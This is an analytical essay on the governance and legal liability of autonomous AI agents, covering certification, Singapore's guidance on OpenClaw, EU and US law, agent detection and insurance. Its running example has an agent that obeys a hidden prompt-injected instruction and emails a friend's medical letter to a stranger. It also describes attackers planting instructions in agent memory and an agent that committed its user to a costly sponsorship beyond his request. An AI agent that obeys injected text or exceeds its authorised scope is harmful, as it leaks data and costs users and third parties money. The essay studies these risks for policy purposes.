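The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent will act at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certificate issuer then runs private tests. If the agent behaves as the case describes, the issuer grants a certificate for that level, and other developers and agents can read it. If not, the developer must revise the agent or the argument.

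Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent first without a user, then adding more help each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is at the observer level, one that needs only a yes or no is at the approver level, and agents that need more help are at lower levels. But an agent may fail alone either because it stopped to wait for approval, as its developer intended, or because it isn't good enough at the task. Only the first limit will still hold when the model improves.

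A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these can void it, and the developer then has to apply again, though a small change might need only a quick review. This suits a company that runs a fixed agent on identical machines, but the user of a personal computer may install a new skill one day and connect her bank the next. A certificate for home use would have to cover a range of tools and visibly stop applying when the user went outside that range.

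Feng and colleagues also point out that an approver-level agent can be nearly as risky as one that acts alone if it needs only a simple approval. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, so a certificate for that level would provide little assurance unless the issuer also tested how people respond to the agent's requests.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has written the most detailed official guidance on these duties, a voluntary framework that its digital ministry (MDDI) announced in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance to organisations on deploying agents responsibly. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

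IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare users. It recommends a central system to issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the organisation can find unusual agents and remove old ones. Each identity should be traceable to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, though this rule restricts an agent little on a user's own laptop, where the user has access to everything.

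One of the framework's case studies shows how a firm can set autonomy by type of task. Dayos, a business software company, scored its internal IT requests on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
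| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

This resembles a mixed default, where engineers focus on the requests that need their attention. However, an access request may not belong in the first group, because withdrawing access later does not recover data that a stranger has already copied.

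IMDA also wants organisations to audit their human approvers. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how fast they respond, since few refusals and quick answers may mean that they aren't reading the requests. But a low refusal rate, like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, doesn't prove carelessness. An employer could learn more by occasionally showing approvers a harmless fake of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

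### Official limits on OpenClaw

In May 2026 IMDA applied its framework to OpenClaw. It advised organisations not to install OpenClaw on main work or personal devices that hold sensitive data, or give it unrestricted access to files and apps. It also told them to enforce approval in the system instead of the prompt, and to test the limits by attempting actions the agent shouldn't be able to take. The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026) reports that IMDA also recommended separate accounts for agents and lasting records of everything they do.

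The advice about devices comes close to making agents "not available" by default on the computer most people use every day. Someone with a spare laptop can follow it, but a separate machine protects only what is stored on the main one. If she connects her mailbox, the agent can delete her messages from either machine.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) followed with its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, which recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a known safe copy instead of restarting it, and cleaning its stored memory where necessary. A restart does not remove instructions an attacker has hidden in that memory. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026), CSA published the advisory on 28 May and addressed it to individuals as well as organisations. Few individuals keep a known safe copy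 of an agent, so in practice they would probably need to delete it, replace its passwords and tokens, and reinstall it.

People Matters reports that in March 2026 the Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies to avoid installing OpenClaw at the office. This report is second-hand, and it doesn't mean that China banned OpenClaw on private computers.

### Binding law and voluntary standards

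The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to Koch and Wellbrock, who apply the requirement to agents, Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough to use it. This does little for households, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The developer still has duties, but a user who sets up an agent at home has none as a deployer, and nobody else has them on her behalf.

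Data protection authorities have also begun to publish on AI agents. Inside Global Tech reports that France's regulator, the CNIL, has issued a note on them, following notes from the British and Spanish regulators.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Companies can build it into their own rules, and ExxonMobil based its review process on it. The framework can therefore bind employees once their employer adopts it, but no employer adopts it on behalf of a private user.

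| Text | Who it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary |
| CSA's OpenClaw advisory | Individuals and organisations | Advice |
| China's reported instruction on OpenClaw | Government agencies and state-owned companies | An order to those bodies, if the report is right |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and professional deployers | Binding |
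| NIST's risk framework | Any organisation | Voluntary |

None of the provisions in the table requires a consumer agent to start out restricted.

### Whether written procedures help

There is little evidence on whether these duties improve what agents do. Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested part of this question in *When Agent Governance Helps* by measuring whether an agent works better with written procedures in its prompt. They used a benchmark of 75 healthcare tasks in which an agent handles a case through 20 simulated apps, and a grader checks the result against a list of requirements.

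Anthropic's Opus 4.8 attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received no added text. In the second, it received a general procedure of about 5,200 characters, with rules on planning, checking and when to involve a person. In the third, it received the same procedure plus advice on making decisions and a specification of what a complete answer to that case had to contain. Johnson and Naimi wrote the specifications from the case's documents and published standards, without using the answer key. The table shows the share of tasks completed on a single attempt, with 25 tasks in each row.

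| Task type | No added text | General procedure | Specification for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an insurer's approval before treatment | 24% | 40% | 68% |
| Reviewing a request for the insurer | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| Managing a patient's continuing care | 40% | 56% | 40% |

On insurance approvals, the agent completed 17 of 25 tasks instead of 10, a rise from 40% to 68%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (23% to 59%, and 48% to 83%). Johnson and Naimi had also improved the specifications by studying failures on the same tasks, so new cases might show a smaller gain. To check this, they removed the facts about each case but kept the general advice, and the agent completed 48%. The general advice therefore accounts for 24 of the 44 points gained over no added text, and the facts about each case for the other 20.

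The results for continuing care are harder to interpret, because the runs used different simulated patients and the figure without added text came from the benchmark's public results. But they suggest that a more specific procedure isn't always better.

The benefit also depended on the model. Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, completed 2 of 20 tasks without added text, 1 with the full procedure, and 4 with a single sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. Johnson and Naimi suspect that a long procedure takes up some of the limited capacity a weaker model has for the task. Capability can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 25 insurance approvals both with and without the general procedure.

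For a small firm, this supports writing down what a finished job looks like, which takes little effort. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it did not test registers, owners, human approval or enforced limits. It also measured whether the agent finished its work correctly, which would not reveal an agent that filed every receipt correctly but also read the medical letters.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

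A register will be incomplete if people don't report what they use. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. They argue that agents make the problem grow faster because they can write scripts and install tools, including other agents. As a hypothetical example, if every 100 unapproved tools lead to ten new ones a month and the firm retires five, the total grows by 5% a month, and 100 tools become about 180 after a year. Canale and Soulis didn't measure the actual growth rate.

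Agent Detector is a Windows program that checks for unapproved agents every hour. Many ordinary programs also connect to the internet and run commands, so behaviour alone doesn't reliably identify an agent. It therefore checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service and combines this with other signs, such as the program's settings and whether it has started a command shell. Agent Detector doesn't read the user's conversations or the contents of their files.

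Canale and Soulis tested it on one computer with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which behaved exactly like agents but contacted ordinary services. They repeated the test five times and counted a detection if it occurred in most runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of certain kinds of program | 9 | 4 |
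| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The detector would probably perform worse in real use. It missed two of the 12 agents in two of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of these programs, and each scan came within seconds of an agent starting, when it is easiest to identify. In a separate test, an agent that connected only occasionally appeared in 15 of 40 scans. The detector can't find some kinds of agent at all, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a computer has none. It flagged none of the nine harmless programs, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 34%.

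When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent. The user must acknowledge the notice, which returns with every scan that still detects the agent. Users can then explain why they need the tool, and the firm can approve it or find a safer one. But the study tested only detection, so it is unknown whether users who see the notice register the agent, remove it, or just dismiss the notice every hour.

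An operating system that gave each agent its own identity could list the agents without inferring their presence from connections and settings. It could also show the list to the owner of a home computer, who has no IT department to install a detector. On a laptop used for both work and personal life, the full list would show an employer which agents an employee uses in her own time, so the employer should see only those that can access its data.

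## Who is liable as agents act with less supervision

No law covered so far requires consumer agents to be restricted by default, but a developer or user has a reason to restrict an agent if they must pay for the harm it does. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. As people supervise agents less, they deliberately choose fewer of the agents' steps, and it becomes harder to say who is liable.

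### Four routes to a claim

Suppose the receipts agent follows a hidden instruction and emails private files to a stranger, including a medical letter that a friend had sent to the user. The user and the friend could each try several kinds of claim.

- Negligence: someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm. The friend might accuse the developer of letting the agent send mail while it read messages from strangers, or the user of ignoring a warning.
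- Product liability: the agent was a defective product. In its strict form, this claim succeeds without proof that the developer was careless.
- Responsibility for an agent's acts: an employer answers for what an employee does on the job, and the friend might argue that the user answers for her agent in the same way.
- Contract: the user relies on what the developer promised her, or a shop holds her to an order that her agent placed.

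The person who planted the instruction is liable too, if anyone can find them.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee is awkward because an employee can be sued as well as the employer. Software has no money and can't appear in court, so any liability for what it does has to fall on a person or company.

Negligence depends on what a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. With the symbols from the earlier comparison of defaults, and *B* for the cost of the precaution, leaving it out is careless if

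*B* < (1 − *r*) × *p* × *H*

In that invented example, a restriction cost $60 and prevented $160 of the $200 in expected harm, so a developer who left it out would fail the test. Reading every approval request costs much more. At 100 requests a day and ten seconds each, it takes about 101 hours a year, worth about $2,000 at $20 an hour, and could prevent at most $200 of harm. On these numbers, a user who skims the requests isn't careless, though it may be careless for a developer to rely on her reading them all.

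### Autonomy as a defence

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarises California's AB 316 as barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else, so the law does not settle whether the developer or the user must pay.

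The second half of the argument is getting weaker as reports of incidents accumulate. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. They argue that after public reports of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys one ought to know the risk. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but doesn't think it shows how to divide the blame when several parties could have foreseen the same harm.

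A small Canadian case reached a similar result to California's law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned information from a company's chatbot rather than an action by a consumer's agent. It would still be hard for a user to persuade a court that her agent alone was responsible for an order it placed.

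### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Member states must implement it in national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Agents already on sale by then stay under the old rules, although a large enough update can turn one into a new product.

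The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several of the details suit agents well:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- Warnings can't make a defective product safe, and manufacturers have to expect some misuse, including lapses of concentration. Since Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, a developer can hardly call careless approval a surprise.
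- If a security weakness makes the product defective, the manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because an attacker exploited it. It can shrink if the injured person was negligent, for instance by not installing an update.
- The manufacturer can't limit or exclude its liability by contract.
- It also answers for add-ons from other companies if it authorised them, but not merely because it left a way to connect them. A skill that the developer presents as part of its agent would probably count, and one that the user found on a forum would not.

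Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The defence is unlikely to help them with prompt injection, which developers have known about for years.

The directive's biggest gap for device agents is that it covers only injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Leaks and invasions of privacy don't count by themselves. If the agent deletes the user's family photographs and she has no backup, the developer may owe her the cost of recovering them. If it emails the friend's medical letter to a stranger, the friend has no claim under the directive, except perhaps for a medically certified psychological illness. Data used for work isn't covered either, even if its owner also uses it privately, so a self-employed user might get nothing for her lost receipts.

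As a result, the directive compensates people for deleted data but not for leaks, even though a leak is irreversible and deleted data can be restored from a backup. This is partly because the EU's data protection law already lets people claim compensation from organisations that mishandle their data. But that law exempts individuals acting purely in their private lives, so the friend could use it only against a company, and would have to show that the company broke a data protection rule.

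Courts in the United States have disagreed about whether software is a product. Strict product liability there also mostly covers injury and property damage, so the friend would rely more on a negligence claim.

### Contracts that an agent makes

Some agents cost their users money without leaking or deleting anything. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

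Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Both laws date from around 2000, when shopping software followed fixed rules and attribution was rarely in doubt. A court applying them to a deal like Heyneman's would have to decide whether a request for a speaking slot authorized the agent to buy a sponsorship.

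The state law also lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system had no way to correct them. It has no equally clear rule for mistakes made by the person's own agent. A user who mistypes an order on a shop's website may therefore have better protection than one whose agent orders the wrong thing. Requiring approval for payments by default would prevent many of these disputes, because the agent could not pay unless the user had agreed to the price.

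### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit in California tested whether a user can send an agent to a platform that doesn't want it there. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to click. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

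Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation, and ordered it to stop. In her view the user's permission didn't replace Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the hacking law applies to a person who gains access to a computer, and that the person here was the user. The assistant was her tool, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. He also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the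 full court to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court did not have to decide whether a user's consent is enough to authorise her agent, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Smith also left open what would happen if a developer had more control over its agent, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other kinds of claim. Amazon can still restrict agents through its contracts with customers.

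The ruling favours the right to delegate, but it may also expose users to liability. If an agent's entry into a shop counts as the user's own, the shop can argue that the user should also be liable for what the agent does there.

### What the terms of service say

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 legal documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by subject. In these contracts, developers generally gave users the rights to whatever the AI produced and made them responsible for checking that it was correct and legal.

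The documents differ in how much risk they pass on to customers. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or what the customer has paid, whichever is greater. Under the same terms, customers use "Actions", which include operating software, at their own risk. Replit and Cursor require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that arise from their use of the product. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims, but not if they switched off or ignored its safety features.

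Treude considers this reasonable for a tool that suggests code for a programmer to check, but less so for one that makes a long series of changes by itself. The contract treats everything the agent does as the user's own act, even if she saw little of it. Under a cap like Anthropic's, a user who has paid $240 for a subscription and loses $20,000 could recover at most $240.

These clauses can't override the EU directive where it applies. The developer also can't use them against a claim by the friend whose letter leaked, because the friend never agreed to them. But if the terms require the user to cover the developer's losses, the developer might pay the friend and then recover the money from the user.

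### Should liability follow autonomy?

The opposite of the developers' approach would be to move liability away from the user as the agent becomes more autonomous. This is attractive because users can prevent a mistake when they start each action, but not when the agent acts while they are asleep.

An agent's level of autonomy is only a rough guide to who could have prevented the harm. A user may choose the highest level against the developer's advice, and a developer may cause harm even at the lowest level if a confirmation window omits the name of the file the agent is about to send. The risk also depends on the agent's permissions, since an unsupervised agent that can't send email is less likely to leak a letter than a closely supervised one that can.

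A rule based on the agent's level of autonomy would also encourage developers to add approval prompts just to avoid liability. If developers were liable only once an agent could act without approval, adding a dialog box to every action would shift liability to the user while doing very little to protect her.

A better test is control, which places liability on whoever could have prevented the particular harm with reasonable effort. The developer controls the model, the defaults and what an approval request shows. The user controls the task and any access she grants beyond the default. The maker of the operating system controls how narrowly access can be granted, and the author of a skill controls what the skill does. Greater autonomy usually moves control towards the developer, so the two rules often agree. Where they disagree, the control test gives the more sensible answer, but applying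 it takes more evidence.

### The example of self-driving cars

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to making liability depend on autonomy. Before a car may drive itself, the government has to authorise it as able to drive safely and legally, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. She still has to insure the car and take over if it signals her to do so with enough warning. The company faces fines or loses its authorisation if the car drives badly.

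Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a crash first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or the driver caused the crash.

For an agent, the equivalent would be a company that obtains approval for a particular product and is responsible for what the product does unsupervised. A fixed service such as Meta's Muse, which runs on Meta's own computers, might fit this model. An agent on a personal laptop fits it less well.

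| | Self-driving car | Device agent |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Driving, on roads with known rules | Whatever the user types |
| The standard | A careful and competent human driver | No agreed equivalent |
| The configuration | Mostly fixed by the manufacturer | Changes when the user adds a skill or an account |
| Handing back control | The car gives the driver time to take over | An email leaves in less than a second |
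| The harm | Usually visible at once | A leak may stay hidden |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Optional, if anyone offers it |

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that robots need clear liability rules especially because they can injure people. But physical injury is also the harm existing law handles best. The victim of a car crash knows about it and can usually identify the car, while someone whose letter is leaked by an agent may never find out.

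The British government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how well it works, even for cars.

### Kolt's account from agency law

Lawyers and economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person acts for another. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies their work to AI, using the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

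Kolt identifies problems with AI agents that also arise with human agents. The user can't see everything the agent does, her instructions leave it a lot of discretion, and it may not serve her interests alone. The usual remedies with people are to pay for good results, watch the work and punish misconduct. Kolt doubts that these will work well for AI agents, because people can't interpret the agents' decisions or keep up with the speed and scale of their actions. He concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

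This account is more useful for showing why a user can't be the only safeguard than for deciding how to divide a particular loss. In the case of the leaked letter, the relevant questions are whether she had authorised the agent to send mail at all and whether she could have noticed that it was about to.

### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao offers a method for dividing the loss, also based on how the law treats people who work together. A court would look at the harmful step, not the whole incident, and use the log to answer four questions. For the leak, the answers would probably be these:

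1. Did a person set a goal? Yes, the user asked the agent to file her receipts.
2. Was the harmful step a means to that goal? No, emailing private files to a stranger has nothing to do with filing receipts.
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions? Yes, if it could send mail.
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yes, because it was irreversible and affected someone else.

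Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal to an employee on a "frolic", who has left the job to do something of their own. The employer is not responsible for what the employee does on a frolic, so by analogy the user is not responsible for the agent, and the developer is liable under strict product liability. If the agent pursues the user's goal badly, for example by emailing her receipts to the wrong accountant, Yao would treat it like an independent contractor, who chooses their own methods. The developer or deployer would usually be liable for a dangerous method unless the user had knowingly approved it.

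The comparison with employees is weaker when an agent goes on a frolic, meaning that it acts outside its assigned task. The law can release an employer because the employee remains liable, but an AI agent can't be liable itself. The victim would have to rely on product liability, and would get nothing if a court didn't accept software as a product or a leak as a kind of damage that product liability covers.

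To meet the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer has to build in four things:

- confirmation before any action that is irreversible, expensive, legally significant or harmful to others
- sources and signs of uncertainty when the agent gives advice
- regular checks that a long task still serves the user's goal
- a tamper-evident log.

A judge can check whether these features exist without assessing the model itself. But the first is vulnerable to approval fatigue, as Yao acknowledges, so an agent could formally meet the standard even if its users approved nearly everything.

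### The allocation in "Delegation Rights"

Prompted by disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses an economic model to compare three rules for whether agents may use a customer's account: the platform decides, the user decides, or the platform must admit any agent certified to an independent standard. If the platform decides, users and developers invest too little in useful automation because the platform can shut them out later. If the user decides, developers invest too little in safety because some of the harm falls on others. Certification avoids the worst of both problems in the paper's simulations, which use illustrative numbers.

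They then suggest how to divide responsibility, on the principle that it belongs to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

| Party | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Agent's developer | Actions outside the authorised scope, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs, false claims of compliance |
| Platform | Unfair exclusion of certified agents, ignoring valid credentials, careless security |
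| User | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failure to update the standard after known risks |

This rule assigns liability according to who had control, but Zhang and Xu say their model doesn't prove it is the best rule. The table also leaves some overlaps in responsibility unresolved. For example, if a user overrides a warning and the agent then exceeds its scope, the user and the developer are both responsible, and a court would still have to divide the loss between them.

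### One leak at five levels of autonomy

The case of the friend's letter shows how these rules differ. Assume that a company sells the agent, the agent could send mail by default, and the friend seeks compensation. The entries for current law are predictions because, as Smith noted, courts have decided almost no cases about responsibility for AI agents.

| User's role | How the letter leaks | Current law, probably | If liability followed autonomy | Reasonable Agent standard |
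|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The agent prepares an email with the files attached, and she presses "send" without looking | Mostly the user | The user | The user, unless the tool was defective or hid the files |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent sends it while she works on her half of the inbox | Shared, since she could see its progress | Mostly the user | The developer |
| 3. Consultant | The agent asks how to sort her spending, and sends the email without asking | Mostly the developer | Shared | The developer |
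| 4. Approver | The agent asks to send the files, and she approves | Shared, depending on what the request showed | Mostly the developer | Shared if the request named the files and recipient, otherwise the developer |
| 5. Observer | The agent sends it at night, and she finds out from the log | Mostly the developer, unless she ignored earlier warnings | The developer | The developer, less a share for any risk she knowingly accepted |

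Under current law, the user's share of liability doesn't fall steadily as the agent becomes more autonomous. The agent has more autonomy when she is an approver than when she is a consultant, but she is probably more exposed to liability as an approver because she could have stopped the email but let it through. This is what we would expect if liability depends on control.

*Delegation Rights* holds the developer liable at most levels unless the user overrode a required warning, because sending private files was outside the scope of the task. The terms of service instead make the user liable at every level.

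Even if the developer is mostly liable, the friend might not win. In Europe the directive doesn't cover the leak, and in the United States the friend would have to show a loss that counts in a negligence claim, which is difficult if the letter caused embarrassment but no expense. If the agent had deleted the user's photographs instead, the user would have a much stronger claim in Europe, however autonomous the agent was.

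### Risky defaults and missing logs

Changing the default or the evidence can matter more than changing the level.

| Change to the case | Current law, probably | Reasonable Agent standard | *Delegation Rights* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could send mail by default, with no confirmation | Helps to show a careless or defective design | Breaches the standard | The developer answers |
| Sending was off, and the user turned it on after a specific warning | Moves part of the loss to the user | Increases her share, but doesn't excuse every later action | She answers if she knowingly overrode the warning |
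| The developer's agent kept no log | Usually makes the claim harder to prove | Counts as evidence of a defect and can shift the burden of proof | The developer answers for the missing log |

A restricted default protects the developer as well as the user. It shows that the developer took a precaution, and it makes any extra access a recorded choice by someone else. This protects the developer only if the choice was specific. A user can see what she is accepting from a permission such as "Allow the agent to send mail to people outside your contacts", but not from a general switch for full autonomy.

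Without a log, nobody may be able to tell whether the agent misread the request, obeyed a hidden instruction or did what the user asked. Under the European Union's directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires, but not if it lacks a log that no law requires. Courts must also presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, and they can ease the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex for the claimant. Yao would go further and hold a missing or selective log against whoever controlled the logging, so that a developer could not improve its position in court by recording less.

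That rule could hurt a user who keeps the log on her own device for privacy. Because she controls the evidence, a court might hold it against her if she wiped the laptop after the leak. To prevent this, the device could warn her before it deletes records of an incident.

### Chilled development

The usual objection to holding developers liable is that they will release fewer useful agents, or only very restricted ones. This problem grows with the size of the risk. If an agent has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $20,000 of harm, full liability costs the developer an average of $2 per user a year, which it can add to the price. At a 1% chance, the cost is $200, and some products would disappear. Without liability, though, those users and their friends would bear the same $200 in harm.

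Unpredictable liability is a better reason to worry, because a developer that can't tell what courts will expect may withdraw a good product or protect itself by constantly asking users for approval. Yao's list of features and the certification Zhang and Xu propose would both make the expectations clearer, though Zhang and Xu acknowledge that certification could become so expensive that only large companies could afford it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Blycha and colleagues date to 16 November 2026, alleges that the company tested powerful models without sufficient safeguards. The case may show which safeguards American courts consider adequate.

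### Users who choose full autonomy

A user who understands the risk may still want an agent that never asks for approval. If only her own files are at stake, it seems fair for her to bear more of the loss. Yao would let an informed, specific choice reduce her claim against the developer, but wouldn't accept a general setting as permission for everything. For example, telling an agent to answer email by itself doesn't authorise it to make up accusations about someone.

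Her choice of setting can't waive the friend's rights. The friend never agreed to the setting and gained nothing from it, so a developer that offers it should expect claims from third parties. The developer therefore has reason to keep a few limits even in the most autonomous mode, such as requiring confirmation before the agent sends other people's documents to a new address.

### Open-source agents

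OpenClaw and similar projects are the hardest case, because there may be nobody able to pay compensation. The European Union's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. Software supplied in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial in most cases.

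Someone who downloads a free agent and connects it to her mailbox has no manufacturer to sue for the agent software. If the agent uses a commercial model, she might argue that the model was a defective component, but a model that resists nearly all attacks may be as safe as the public can expect, and so not defective. A friend harmed by the agent would have only a negligence claim against the user, who chose the agent and gave it access but may also be unable to pay. Making volunteer developers strictly liable would probably end many projects without producing any money for compensation. Preventing harm through restricted defaults matters more for free agents because the people harmed may have no one who can compensate them.

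### Whether insurance answers the objections

Insurance can pay a victim when the person at fault can't, and it turns a developer's unpredictable risk into a regular cost. Yao notes that the insurer HSB introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Insurers could also encourage safer defaults by charging less for agents that keep logs and confirm risky actions. Zhang and Xu suggest requiring developers of high-risk agents to buy insurance or post a bond before certification, which would ensure that some money was available to pay victims.

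But an insurer has to estimate how often agents cause harm, and nobody knows how often they do. The evidence from incidents can't rule out either the $2 or the $200 in the earlier example. Losses may also happen together, unlike car crashes in different cities. If a single mass email fooled 100 agents on the same day, at $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 million.

Insurance gives people less reason to be careful unless the premium depends on the precautions they take. Blycha and colleagues consider strict liability for deployers impractical without infrastructure that lets them manage and insure the risk. For a household, that would mean at least a log that an insurer can read and a record of what the user allowed. Under a British-style rule, the insurer would pay first and argue about fault afterwards, which would spare the injured person a lawsuit against a software company. But somebody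 would have to insure every agent, and an open-source agent on a private laptop has no equivalent of a number plate that would let others check whether it is insured.
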